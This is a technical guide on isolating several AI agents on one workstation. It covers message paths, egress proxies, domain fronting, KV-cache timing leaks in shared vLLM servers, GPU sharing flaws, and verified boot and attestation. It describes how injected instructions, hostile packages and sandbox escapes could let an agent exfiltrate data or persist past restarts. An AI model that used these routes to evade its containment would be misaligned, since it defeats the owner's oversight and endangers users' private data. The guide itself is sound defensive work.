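If *n* agents may all message one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1) directed paths between them. Three agents have 6 paths, ten have 90, and an eleventh adds 20 more. Each path can carry an injected instruction or a stolen file, so each needs a justification and a rule.

If the agents may talk only to a hub, such as the broker, each agent has one connection, so ten agents have 10 and an eleventh adds one. Counting each direction separately, ten agents have 20 links, compared with 90 if every agent could talk directly to every other.

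The hub reduces risk only if it checks the messages it forwards. If it forwards any message to any agent, all 90 paths exist again, but the network rules no longer show them.

Agents can also bypass the hub through shared files. Docker Sandboxes forbids direct connections between sandboxes, but several sandboxes can share a folder of skills on the host. A sandbox with write access to that folder can change the instructions that agents in the others later follow. Docker therefore says that sandboxes sharing the folder also share a trust boundary.

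### Rules for the workstation

On the workstation, each agent has a socket to the model server and one to the process that copies files. The remaining permissions are short enough to fit in a table:

| Program | May connect to | Through |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The package registry, for downloads only | The egress proxy |
| Coding agent | Its own repository on the code host | The repository process of the broker |
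| Mail agent | The mailbox | The mail process of the broker |
| Research agent | Public websites on port 443 | The egress proxy |
| Egress proxy | Public addresses on port 443, as the agents' rules permit | The host's network |
| Mail process | The mail server | The host's network |
| Repository process | The code host | The host's network |
| Model server and copying process | Nothing outside the machine | – |

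The machine accepts no connections from the office network. The proxy blocks every agent's requests to private and local addresses, so the research agent can't open the office router's settings page or an internal wiki.

"Public websites" is the weakest entry in the table because it is broad enough to include sites that an attacker runs. Limiting the research agent to reading pages wouldn't stop a leak, because the web address it requests can itself contain data. The protection comes from giving the agent little worth stealing. It holds no credentials, and the copying process won't bring it anything from the other two agents, but its searches can still reveal what the owner is working on.

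### Permitted sites that accept stolen data

A list of permitted sites limits where data can go, but many sites accept data from anybody. Docker warns that permitting github.com permits access to all the content its users put there. A hostile package can also include a token for its author's GitHub account and use it to upload source code there, without needing the owner's credentials. The proxy detects only a connection to a permitted site.

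Credential injection can fail in the same way. According to stack.watch, Docker Sandboxes could forward a credential that a program supplied along with the one its proxy added (CVE-2026-105452). Some services might then have accepted the request as coming from the attacker's account and stored the data there. A proxy should remove every credential it did not add. The workstation avoids most of this problem because the repository process builds each request to the code host from checked fields.

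A proxy that decrypts traffic can also restrict requests by type and by path. For example, it can allow downloads from the package registry but refuse uploads. Vercel's sandboxes can forward requests for a chosen domain to the owner's own proxy, which could apply such a rule. Refusing uploads works well for the registry because the attacker doesn't control it, but even a single download request to a site the attacker runs can carry data out.

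### Sites that share an address

Large hosting networks serve thousands of sites from the same IP addresses. A firewall rule that permits one address permits every site behind it, so rules should use domain names where possible. Vercel gives the example of malware hidden in cloud storage. Its domain rules can permit a single Amazon S3 storage bucket without opening the rest of the service.

Names aren't completely reliable either. In an encrypted web connection, the site's name usually appears once in the unencrypted opening and again inside the encrypted request. Some hosting networks deliver the request according to the second name, so a program can put a permitted name in the opening and a different one inside, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy can detect the mismatch and refuse the connection only if it decrypts the traffic.

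A proxy that decrypts traffic can read everything the agent sends and receives, so a flaw in it exposes more. Some programs accept only a particular site's certificate and stop working when the proxy presents its own. Docker's earlier documentation offered a bypass for such programs and noted that the proxy then could not detect domain fronting. The owner should grant this bypass to one exact domain name at a time.

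### Services that lend their own reach

Suppose the owner replaces the public registry with a package mirror in the office and lets the coding agent contact only that mirror. If the mirror has an open internet connection and fetches any address a client names, the agent can still reach the whole internet through it. An attacker who exploits a flaw to take over the mirror gets the same access, and perhaps access to the office network too.

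Tools can also let an agent get around network restrictions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to functions. According to Docker's *Architecture*, Docker Sandboxes puts an MCP gateway on the host, separate from the web proxy. Tool servers that the owner installs locally run on the host with the host's permissions. If one of them can fetch web pages, an agent in a Locked Down sandbox can use it to read sites that the proxy would block.

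The owner should therefore give every permitted service its own egress rules. The mirror needs to contact only the registry it copies, and a tool server can run in its own sandbox with its own allowlist. For each agent, the owner should trace the chain of services and check what the last one can reach.

Internal services also need the same precautions as public ones. An agent that has read a hostile web page can send a service anything an outsider could, so the service needs authentication and prompt updates even if only local programs can connect. It should offer only the operations that the agents need. The mirror, for example, does not need to accept uploads from the coding agent.

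### What unusual traffic reveals

Because some permitted sites will always accept data, the owner also has to monitor how much the agent sends. Suppose the coding agent normally sends 2 MB a day in package requests, and the compressed repository is 40 MB. An upload of the whole repository would stand out immediately. With a limit of 5 MB a day, the upload would take at least eight days, and an alert could reach the owner on the first day.

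Docker's policy log counts requests to each site but doesn't show how much data they carried, so the owner would need another tool to measure that. Limiting data volume also does little to protect small secrets. The 32-byte key from the DNS example would go unnoticed among the ordinary package requests, so the agent shouldn't hold it at all.

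## Can several agents safely share a model server and a GPU?

Even with strict egress rules, all three agents on the workstation send their prompts to one model server. These prompts include source code, private mail and text from hostile web pages. An attacker who took over the server could read all of this text and, by changing the server's replies, choose what each agent does next. The sandboxes and the broker would still limit those actions, but the mail agent could, for example, send anything to its approved recipients.

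### Two requests on one server

Suppose the mail agent sends a prompt of 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that contains an accountant's message. At the same moment, the coding agent sends 8,000 tokens of source code. The server runs vLLM, a widely used open-source program.

1. **Authentication.** The server checks the key in each request. The key only decides whether a client may use the server, which doesn't set aside a separate area for each client.
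2. **Queue.** The server turns both prompts into tokens and puts them in one queue in main memory.
3. **Cache lookup.** It checks whether GPU memory already holds results for the beginning of either prompt.
4. **Prefill.** The GPU processes the rest of each prompt and computes two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values. The server stores them in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token of the reply.
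5. **Decoding.** The GPU writes both replies one token at a time. To save time, the server combines the two requests into a batch, so a single GPU operation works on both.
6. **Reply.** The server sends each token to the connection that its request came from.

A 20 GB model might need about 0.2 MB of KV cache per token. At that rate, the mail prompt takes up 0.6 GB and the coding prompt 1.6 GB. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that all requests take blocks from one pool. With the usual 16 tokens per block, the coding prompt fills 500 blocks, and any of them may be next to a block from the accountant's message.

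Only the server's own records show which block belongs to which request. The GPU treats the server as one program that may read all of its memory. An error in those records could put the accountant's figures into the coding agent's reply, and no kernel or sandbox would detect it.

When a request finishes, vLLM returns its blocks to the pool but keeps their data available for later prompts that begin with the same text. When it needs the space, it deletes a block's index entry and reuses the block. The documented procedure doesn't include erasing the old contents first.

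### Calls that need no key

According to vLLM's *Security*, the server's key protects only URL paths that start with certain prefixes, such as /v1. Without a key, any program that can connect to the server can use other paths to generate text, pause the server, cancel other clients' requests or change the model's weights. A development mode, which is off by default, adds a call that can run almost any internal function.

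A hostile package in the coding agent's container could therefore stop the mail agent's work without knowing any password. To prevent this, vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a small program in front of the server that forwards only approved calls. On the workstation, the proxy would give each agent its own socket and accept only requests to generate text. It should also limit the size of each request, because by default one request can ask for up to 16,384 alternative replies, and an agent normally needs only one.

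Some models accept images, and a client can give the server a web address to fetch an image from. Without restrictions, the coding agent could use such an address to reach the office network through the server. vLLM can limit downloads to listed domains and refuse redirects. The workstation's server has no outside connection, so most of these requests would fail, but the gateway should still reject web addresses if the agents only need text.

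The server may also open ports that the owner doesn't know about. vLLM uses a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch that can listen on all of the machine's network interfaces, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. This component has no access control, so the server, like the agents, needs its own network namespace.

### Files and flaws that endanger the server

Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. Older PyTorch files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. The safetensors format holds only numbers and their descriptions, so it is safer. Some models also come with Python files, and the owner should keep the option to run these files turned off unless someone has reviewed them.

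vLLM's cache folder presents the same danger. It holds compiled code, among other things, and vLLM loads it without checking whether anyone has changed it. By default the folder is in the home folder of the account that runs the server. If the coding agent ran under that account, or if somebody mounted the home folder in its container, a hostile package could plant code there for the server to run.

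Flaws in serving software can also let one client affect another's replies. vLLM finds cached blocks by a hash of their text. If two different texts had the same hash, the server could reuse the wrong results. *Submit #509958* (kexinoh, 2025), a public vulnerability report, describes this problem in AIBrix 0.2.0, which manages vLLM on clusters. Its hashes were predictable, so an attacker could prepare different texts with the same hash and corrupt other users' replies. The proposed fix was to add a secret random value to the hash calculation.

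Since version 0.11, vLLM has hashed text with SHA-256 by default, and nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. vLLM still offers a faster, weaker hash, but agents that don't trust each other shouldn't share a server that uses it.

### What a faster reply reveals

Many prompts begin with the same long instructions. Prefix caching saves time by reusing the keys and values for the opening text that a new prompt shares with an earlier one. Each block's hash also covers the previous block's hash, so a block matches only if all the text before it matches too.

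An agent can time its own requests to learn whether another agent has recently sent the same text, because the reply starts measurably sooner when the beginning of the prompt is already in the cache. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B under vLLM on an Nvidia A100. With a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the reply arrived after 32.8 ms if the beginning was cached and after 149.6 ms if it was not.

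Suppose the mail agent's prompts contain fixed instructions followed by a bank account number. We have assumed the attacker knows the instructions, so a hostile package in the coding agent's container only has to guess the number. An unusually fast reply suggests a correct guess.

The difficulty of guessing depends on how much the attacker already knows. For free text, Addagada estimates about 10^83 possibilities for one block of 16 tokens. An eight-digit account number has only 10^8 possibilities, or 10,000 if the attacker knows the first four digits. Testing all 10,000 at 150 ms each takes 25 minutes. Addagada points out that confirming one suspected number takes a single request.

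That assumes a clear timing signal. In these measurements, caching saved 117 ms over 2,119 tokens, or about 0.9 ms per block if the saving is proportional to length. If the account number is in the last block that the prompts share, the attacker has to detect a difference of about 0.9 ms. If 1,000 tokens of known text follow the number, a correct guess saves about 55 ms. Repeating a guess doesn't help much unless the attacker first removes the entry from the cache, because the first attempt caches the guessed text and makes later attempts fast whether or not the guess was right.

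### How often the attacks succeed

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that users of a shared server could reconstruct each other's prompts through the KV cache. Other researchers have since published variants. For *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) assembled 500 medical prompts from public data and tried three attacks on that set. They used SGLang, another open-source model server, on Nvidia A40 GPUs.

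| Attack | What the attacker tries to recover | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | The next token, from 467 candidates | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| InputSnatch | A patient's name and condition, from 500 of each | 0.0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
| OptiLeak | Tokens at sensitive positions, from the order in which replies arrive | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

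EarlyBird and InputSnatch work better on larger models, which take longer to process a prompt and so save more time when the text is in the cache. OptiLeak depends on how SGLang chooses which request to serve next, so model size matters less.

Yan and Zhang deliberately chose settings that helped the attacker. The server handled one request at a time and cached single tokens instead of blocks of 16. Recent versions of vLLM don't allow single-token blocks, so success rates on the workstation should be lower, though the known-template attack on the account number would remain possible.

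Other users' requests also hide the timing signal. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, while real users were working on it. Under ordinary traffic, a cached request was faster than an uncached one in 65% of comparisons, where 50% would mean timing reveals nothing. The figure fell to 53.1% when artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time, but rose again to 57.4% at full load.

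Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *CacheSolidarity* that high load, short prompts, small models and fast GPUs all make the leak harder to exploit. But busy periods don't protect the workstation, because its server has only three agents and is often idle, and a hostile package can wait until night. Abu Bakar doesn't present load as a defence either.

### A separate cache for each agent

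vLLM can add a value called a salt to the hash of a prompt's first block. The salt changes all the later hashes as well, so only requests with the same salt can share cached text. According to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM added this option after researchers reported the timing leak as CVE-2025-46570. By default, it still shares the cache among all clients.

In Yan and Zhang's tests, salts and separate caches reduced the success rate of all three attacks to between 0 and 1%. On the workstation, the gateway should give each agent a long random salt and replace any salt that the agent supplies. Otherwise a package that learned the mail agent's salt could use it.

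The vLLM project says salting protects users "without compromising performance", but Yan and Zhang found that it increased the median wait for the first token by 44 to 46% on their largest model. Their test simulated 500 users whose prompts began with the same text, so isolation forced the server to process that text repeatedly.

With three agents, the difference would be barely noticeable. Even if their prompts began with the same 2,119 tokens, each agent would lose about 117 ms the first time, then reuse its own copy until the server needed the space. The two additional copies would take up about 0.85 GB. The agents have different jobs and mostly different instructions, so the actual delay and extra space should be smaller still.

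Large services have more to gain from sharing, and researchers have proposed several compromises for them:

- *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) suggested sharing only longer stretches of text. That makes free text harder to guess, but as Addagada's account-number example shows, it doesn't help when the attacker knows the template.
- CacheSolidarity stops further sharing once two users have used the same beginning. It reduced latency by up to 30% compared with full isolation, but left 3 to 4% of the prompts with secrets unprotected. Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation where security must be absolute.
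- Mirage keeps the shared cache but delays replies when someone tries many continuations of a sensitive beginning. It held all three attacks to 0.4% or less in Yan and Zhang's own tests.
- Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ, which would preserve an estimated 93% of the time saved. The paper tests its defences only in simulation.

An owner who uses a hosted model doesn't control the salt. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI shares its cache within an organisation and Anthropic within a workspace, so agents under one account may share a cache. Agents can also share a cache if a broker sends all their requests with one key. According to Promptfoo, which sells security tests for AI, a study called *KeyPooling* found that customers shared cached text in five gateway configurations set up to pool their requests. At Anthropic, the owner could give each agent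 its own workspace and key to keep their caches separate.

### Four ways to share the GPU

The agents only exchange text with the server, so none of them needs direct access to the GPU. Denying them access prevents a hostile package from running its own code on the GPU. The owner should also turn off graphics acceleration in the research agent's browser. Sharing a GPU is necessary only when the machine runs a second model server or the coding agent has to test GPU programs.

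With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs work from several programs at the same time, which is more efficient when each program uses only part of the card. Nvidia designed MPS mainly for cooperating programs. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one card into as many as seven hardware partitions, but only data-centre GPUs and a few workstation cards support it. Passthrough assigns a whole card to one virtual machine.

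| | Memory | Faults | Processing and bandwidth | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces, but one program can use up the memory | A serious fault can force a reset that stops every program | Programs take turns, with no guaranteed bandwidth | Shared, on the host |
| MPS | Separate address spaces on current cards, with optional limits | A fatal fault in one program can end the others | Optional limits on processing, shared bandwidth | Shared, on the host |
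| MIG | A fixed part of the card's memory for each partition | Mostly confined to one partition | A fixed share for each partition | Shared, when the partitions serve containers |
| Passthrough | The whole card belongs to one virtual machine | Usually confined to that virtual machine | The whole card | Inside the virtual machine |

Time-slicing is reasonable for two model servers that the same owner installed and trusts. MPS would be a poor choice for agents that might be hostile, since one could stop the others by crashing. MIG keeps a crash from affecting the other agents and keeps one program from taking all the GPU memory, but it leaves the shared driver exposed to attack.

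### The driver beneath a separate kernel

Part of a GPU driver runs inside the host's kernel with full privileges. Programs use the GPU by sending the driver requests through device files. Suppose the coding agent runs under gVisor and needs the GPU for its tests. gVisor gives the agent its own kernel for operations such as opening files, but it can provide GPU access only by forwarding selected requests to the host's driver. A flaw in the driver code that handles those requests could give the agent control of the host.

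Passthrough avoids this because the driver runs in the virtual machine. An agent that exploits the driver takes over only the guest kernel. The host relies on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can access, to keep the card out of memory outside that virtual machine. The card's firmware also has to resist tampering, because an attacker who altered it might affect the next virtual machine that used the card.

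While a GPU is passed through to one virtual machine, the host and the other virtual machines can't use it. On a workstation with one GPU, it makes sense to give the GPU to a virtual machine that runs the model server. The agents can reach the server through the gateway, and the owner can connect the screen to the processor's built-in graphics.

### Flaws in Nvidia's container tools

A container that uses an Nvidia GPU needs the card's device files and driver libraries. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, running with root privileges on the host, adds them while the container is starting. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore let code escape the container even if the owner has configured everything else correctly.

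The security company Wiz found such a flaw, NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266), in all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. According to Digital Watch's *Nvidia’s container toolkit patched after critical bug*, a malicious container could use it to become root on the host. Wiz advises upgrading to the latest version.

On 1 July 2026, Nvidia published another vulnerability, CVE-2026-24260, which could also let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 and lists every version up to 1.19.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says version 1.19.1 fixes it and offers no workaround for older versions.

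The 2026 flaw is a race condition, which lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Nvidia had already fixed race conditions in the same toolkit twice. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* describes the earlier one, CVE-2024-0132, and Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced the fix for the later one, CVE-2025-23359. Given that history, more such flaws are likely.

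On the workstation, only the model server's container needs the toolkit. The owner chooses that container's image, so an attacker would have to tamper with it or get the owner to install a malicious one. The agents' containers should start without the toolkit, and no agent should be able to start GPU containers through the broker.

### Leftover data and flipped bits

A GPU can leak data between programs if nothing clears its memory when one program finishes and another starts. The best-known case was LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination that Trail of Bits published in January 2024. It let one program read what another had left in the GPU's small, fast local memory, and the researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's replies. Nvidia's GPUs were not vulnerable, but it is still sensible to reset any maker's card before moving it from one virtual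 machine to another.

Memory faults are a more current concern. Rowhammer attacks read some rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. GPUHammer, an earlier Rowhammer attack on GPUs, only corrupted data. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported three stronger attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge.

GPUBreach changes bits in the GPU's page tables, which control which parts of the card's memory each program can use. This lets an ordinary program read and write the memory of every other program on the GPU. It can then exploit bugs in Nvidia's driver to become root on the host. The researchers could also read a language model's weights and reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0%, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*.

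According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GeForge can also lead to root access, but only if the IOMMU is off. The GPUBreach attack works with the IOMMU on. heise online says GDDRHammer does not lead to a root shell, but GDDRHammer co-author Andrew Kwong, quoted in *New Rowhammer Attacks on NVIDIA GPUs Allow Full Host System Takeover*, says it gives access to all of the processor's memory and so compromises the whole machine.

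The attacks work on real cards with GDDR6 memory. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that GeForge changed 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. OffSeq's *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6* (2026), which summarises an article by the security company Kaspersky, says error-correcting memory effectively prevents all three attacks on cards that support it. It also recommends turning on the IOMMU and updating the driver, but says emergency measures are unnecessary because the attacks are complex.

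That assessment seems right for the workstation, because all three attacks require running code on the GPU and the agents can only send prompts. A hostile package would first have to take over the model server. The risk would be much higher if the coding agent could run its tests on the GPU.

### One copy of the model or three

The remaining decision is how many servers to run. Suppose the workstation's GPU has 48 GB of memory and the model takes up 20 GB. Each server needs perhaps another 2 GB to work in, and the KV cache uses 0.2 MB per token. Separate servers normally can't share one copy of the model, so each has to load its own.

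| Layout | Model and working memory | Left for the KV cache | What an attacker gains by taking over one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared server | 22 GB of 48 GB | 26 GB, or 130,000 tokens | The prompts and replies of all three agents |
| Two servers on the same GPU, one for mail and one for the other agents | 44 GB of 48 GB | 4 GB, or 10,000 tokens per server | One group's prompts and replies, and the other group's too if the driver has a suitable flaw |
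| Three servers on the same GPU | 66 GB, which does not fit | None | – |
| Three servers, each with its own 24 GB GPU | 66 GB of 72 GB | 6 GB, or 10,000 tokens per agent | One agent's prompts and replies, if each server and GPU has its own virtual machine |

The first layout leaves plenty of room for long prompts. With two full copies of the model, the coding agent's 8,000-token prompt would nearly fill its server's cache, and the research agent would often have to wait. The same constraint applies to real models. Pennas and colleagues report that Llama2-13B takes up 24.3 GB of a 40 GB card, which leaves 15.7 GB for the cache and no room for a second copy.

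One shared server is defensible for this workstation if it sits behind the gateway, uses a salt for each agent and has no internet access. Its main weakness is that a single flaw in the serving software could expose the mail to a hostile package.

To remove that weakness, the owner could run a smaller model for the mail agent. With a 5 GB model for mail and the 20 GB model for the other two, the servers would need 29 GB in total and leave 19 GB for their caches. The smaller model might write worse drafts or be easier to mislead with an injected instruction, so the owner should test it on old messages first. A GPU for each agent makes sense mainly when the agents belong to different people or have to run their own GPU code.

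## What do verified boot and hardware attestation prove?

The separation between the agents depends on programs that the host loads when it starts, including the kernel, the broker, the egress proxy and the gateway in front of the model server. An attacker who became root once, perhaps through a kernel flaw such as GhostLock, could replace any of these programs on disk. If the owner then patched the flaw and restarted, the machine would still load the attacker's version. Verified boot prevents this by having each stage of start-up check the next before running it. Attestation gives someone outside the machine signed evidence of which software it loaded at start-up.

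### From power-on to the first agent

The firmware, stored in a chip on the motherboard, runs first. On most PCs it follows the UEFI standard and includes Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of boot programs. According to the security company ESET, the firmware runs a program only if it matches a list of trusted certificates and hashes (db) and doesn't match a list of revoked ones (dbx).

Most PCs come with Microsoft's certificates on the trusted list. Linux distributions update their boot loaders too often for Microsoft to sign each one, so Microsoft signs a small program called a shim. The shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check the next stage. On the workstation, the whole chain could look like this:

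| Stage | Checked by | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Fixed code in the processor, on machines that support it | The maker's key |
| Shim | Firmware | The trusted and revoked lists |
| Boot loader, usually GRUB | Shim | The distribution's certificate |
| Kernel, with its start-up programs and settings | Boot loader | The same certificate, or the owner's own |
| System image, with the broker, proxies, model server and container runtime | Kernel | One hash in the kernel's settings |
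| Container images | Container runtime | Hashes listed in the system image |

On an ordinary Linux installation, the checks end at the kernel. An attacker with root could replace the broker without changing the signed kernel, so the owner has to add checks for the remaining stages. The kernel's settings need a signature too, because they determine which system image the kernel accepts. A unified kernel image puts the kernel, its start-up programs and its settings into one signed file.

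Container engines normally check an image's hash when they download it, but don't recheck the unpacked files at every start. A Linux feature called fs-verity can protect individual files by making them read-only and checking every later read against stored hashes, according to its documentation on AlmaLinux's site. For three agents, it is simpler to store their container images inside the verified system image.

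### Refusing altered code and recording it

Verified boot blocks altered code from running. Measured boot lets the code run but first records its hash, called a measurement, in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a security chip or a protected function of the processor.

The TPM keeps the record in registers that start at a fixed value, usually zero. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then calculates

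new value = hash(old value joined to measurement).

If *r*₀ is the starting value and *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the hashes of the shim, the boot loader and the kernel, the register goes through these values:

*r*₁ = H(*r*₀ ‖ *m*₁), *r*₂ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂), *r*₃ = H(*r*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

With SHA-256, each step turns 64 bytes into 32. If an attacker has altered the boot loader, *r*₂ differs from its usual value, because the shim measures the loader before running it. The altered loader can submit a false measurement for the kernel, but to get the usual *r*₃ it would have to find an input with that SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do. Restarting the machine resets the register but also restarts the measuring. A real TPM has several such registers for different parts of the start-up.

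The final value doesn't show which stage changed, so the boot programs also write each measurement to a log in ordinary memory. Anyone who checks the log repeats the calculation with the logged measurements. If the result matches the register's value, the log is complete and in the right order.

Measured boot relies on the stage that takes the first measurement, because nothing measures that stage. It also provides no protection until someone compares the registers with their expected values. But it can detect changes that verified boot permits. Secure Boot accepts any program with a trusted signature, including another distribution's boot loader or last year's kernel, but each of these produces different register values.

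### Secrets that open only after the right start

The TPM can make this comparison itself. The owner seals a secret, such as the key that encrypts the broker's stored credentials, to the expected register values. The TPM then releases the secret only when its registers hold those values. If an attacker has replaced the kernel, the machine may still start, but the broker can't decrypt the mailbox token.

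A legitimate kernel update also changes the registers. Before restarting, the owner has to either seal the key again to the values the new kernel will produce or have sealed it to a public key, in which case the TPM accepts any set of values signed with the matching private key. Either way, the owner needs a recovery key stored elsewhere, because a firmware update can change the registers unexpectedly.

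Once the TPM releases a key, the key is in memory, where an attacker who later takes over the kernel can read it. After unlocking the credentials, the start-up programs can at least submit one more measurement. This changes the register, so no program can unseal the key again until the next restart.

### One changed block in a 4 GiB image

dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel, checks each piece of a system image only when a program reads it, since checking the whole image before every start would be slow. The kernel documentation page *dm-verity* describes a hash tree with a single hash at the top, which the rest of the boot chain has to protect.

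Suppose the workstation's system image is 4 GiB and dm-verity divides it into 1,048,576 data blocks of 4 KiB each. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so one 4 KiB block holds 128 hashes.

| Level | Blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,048,576 | The system image |
| First hash level | 8,192 | One hash for each data block |
| Second hash level | 64 | One hash for each block of the first hash level |
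| Top | 1 | 64 hashes, one for each block of the second level |

The 8,257 hash blocks take up about 32 MiB, or 0.8% of the image's size. The hash of the top block is the root hash, which the owner puts in the signed kernel settings.

Suppose an attacker changes data block 500,000, which contains part of the broker. When the broker starts, the kernel reads the block, calculates its hash and compares it with the stored hash in block 3,906 of the first level. The hashes don't match, so the read fails. If the attacker also updated the stored hash, block 3,906 would no longer match its own hash in block 30 of the second level. Updating that hash would change block 30, and updating the top block to match would change the root hash, which the signature protects.

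A read therefore needs at most four hash calculations, and only one if the relevant hash blocks are already in memory. The image is read-only while dm-verity is in use. The same method would suit the model's weights, since the server never changes them. The hashes would add about 160 MB to a 20 GB model.

Two options weaken the protection. With "ignore_corruption", the kernel records a failed check but still gives the program the altered data. With "check_at_most_once", the kernel checks each data block only the first time it is read from disk, so it detects changes made while the machine was off but can miss later ones. Even with both options off, an attacker who can write to the disk can stop the broker from starting by damaging one of its blocks.

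### Updates that can't go backwards

Because the system image is read-only, the owner updates it by replacing the whole image. The machine usually keeps two copies. The updater writes the new version over the unused copy, checks its signature and restarts the machine from it. If the new version fails to start, the machine returns to the old one.

A signature shows who made an image, but an old image with a known flaw is still correctly signed. An attacker with root could reinstall last month's kernel and exploit GhostLock again. Rollback protection prevents this by refusing to boot any image below a minimum version number, which is stored where the attacker can't lower it, such as in a TPM counter that only goes up. The owner should raise the minimum only after the new version has run successfully, or the machine will have no version to return to if the new one fails.

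Secure Boot originally had no version numbers, so it revoked each bad program by adding its hash to the revoked list, which has little space. According to ESET, the response to BootHole, a 2020 flaw in GRUB, added 150 hashes and three certificates, which used about 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available. Newer shims therefore use Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which gives each component a generation number that goes up with every security fix. The shim blocks any component, including itself, whose number is below the current minimum.

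### Signed programs that bypass Secure Boot

SBAT works only if the shim supports it, which shims before version 15.3 do not. In July 2026, ESET described 11 forgotten shims, version 0.9 or older, that still had valid Microsoft signatures. An attacker could copy one of them and an old version of GRUB to almost any PC that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party programs, and then run unsigned code before the operating system started. This worked even if the affected software had never been installed on the PC. Microsoft revoked the shims on 9 June.

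The 2011 certificate's expiry on 27 June didn't fix the problem, because the firmware ignores expiry dates when it checks signatures. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-21265*, the certificate that signs changes to both lists expired on 24 June. A PC without the replacement certificate could therefore miss later revocations signed with it.

CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) describes the same weakness in diagnostic tools signed by PC makers, including command shells that can change memory or firmware settings before the operating system starts. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to use them, but the resulting malware can survive reinstalling the operating system. The remedy is again to revoke the tools. Most of the 27 vendors that CERT/CC listed had sent no statement by 18 June.

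Revocation can also stop a machine from starting. SecurityWeek reports CERT/CC's advice to update the trusted list before the revoked list, so that the firmware already accepts the replacements. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* says that its mitigations for a 2023 flaw are off by default, because revoking old boot managers could cause problems on some machines. Monthly updates alone may therefore not close every known bypass.

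The workstation runs only one operating system, so its owner could remove Microsoft's certificates and trust only their own key. None of the forgotten shims would then start. But the firmware on some graphics cards and other devices also relies on Microsoft's third-party certificate, and without it the screen might stay dark during start-up. The owner should have a recovery method ready when testing the change.

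These bypasses help an agent only after it has escaped its sandbox and become root on the host. Secure Boot can't prevent either step, but it can keep the agent from retaining control after the next restart.

### Evidence for another machine

An altered kernel could falsely report to the owner that all checks had passed, so a different machine has to check the evidence. This verifier could be the owner's laptop or a server that issues the broker's credentials. It sends the workstation a random number, which the TPM signs together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the TPM. The verifier checks the signature and the random number to make sure the evidence isn't an old recording, then compares the register values with its approved list. If they match, it can release a credential that expires after a day.

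Checking a measurement against a list of approved hashes is only as reliable as the list. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's hardware for confidential virtual machines, describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If somebody built a backdoor into the broker before the owner approved its hash, attestation will correctly identify it as the approved broker.

The registers also do not change when an attacker takes over a program that is already running. Suppose the workstation starts correctly at 9:00 and a hostile package exploits a kernel flaw at 11:00. At noon, the verifier sends a new random number and asks for evidence. It gets back the same register values as at 9:00, along with that number and a valid signature. A restart would remove code that existed only in memory, but the attacker could use the same flaw again until the owner patched it.

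### What has to stay writable

Verified boot can't cover the agents' memories, workspaces or changeable settings. The mail agent may update its notes every hour, so the owner can't sign each version in advance. If one of those notes contains an injected instruction, the agent loads it into its prompt after every restart, even though every program on the machine is correct. A hostile package that the coding agent installed in its workspace also remains there after a restart.

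The owner can reduce how much survives a restart. Tool permissions and standing instructions belong in the read-only image, because the agents don't need to change them. The runtime can delete scratch folders and installed packages at each start, then reinstall the packages from a reviewed list. The owner can also keep dated snapshots of an agent's notes and restore one from before an attack, but the agent then loses everything useful it has written since.

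### Virtual machines that the host can't read

The host's kernel can read the memory of an ordinary microVM. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host never receives. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

Asad and colleagues, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, describe three guarantees of SEV-SNP. The host can't read the virtual machine's memory or processor registers. The hardware records which virtual machine owns each page, so it detects attempts to alter the memory, including swapping pages or restoring old contents. A separate security processor on the chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report, so a verifier can check those contents before sending the virtual machine a disk key.

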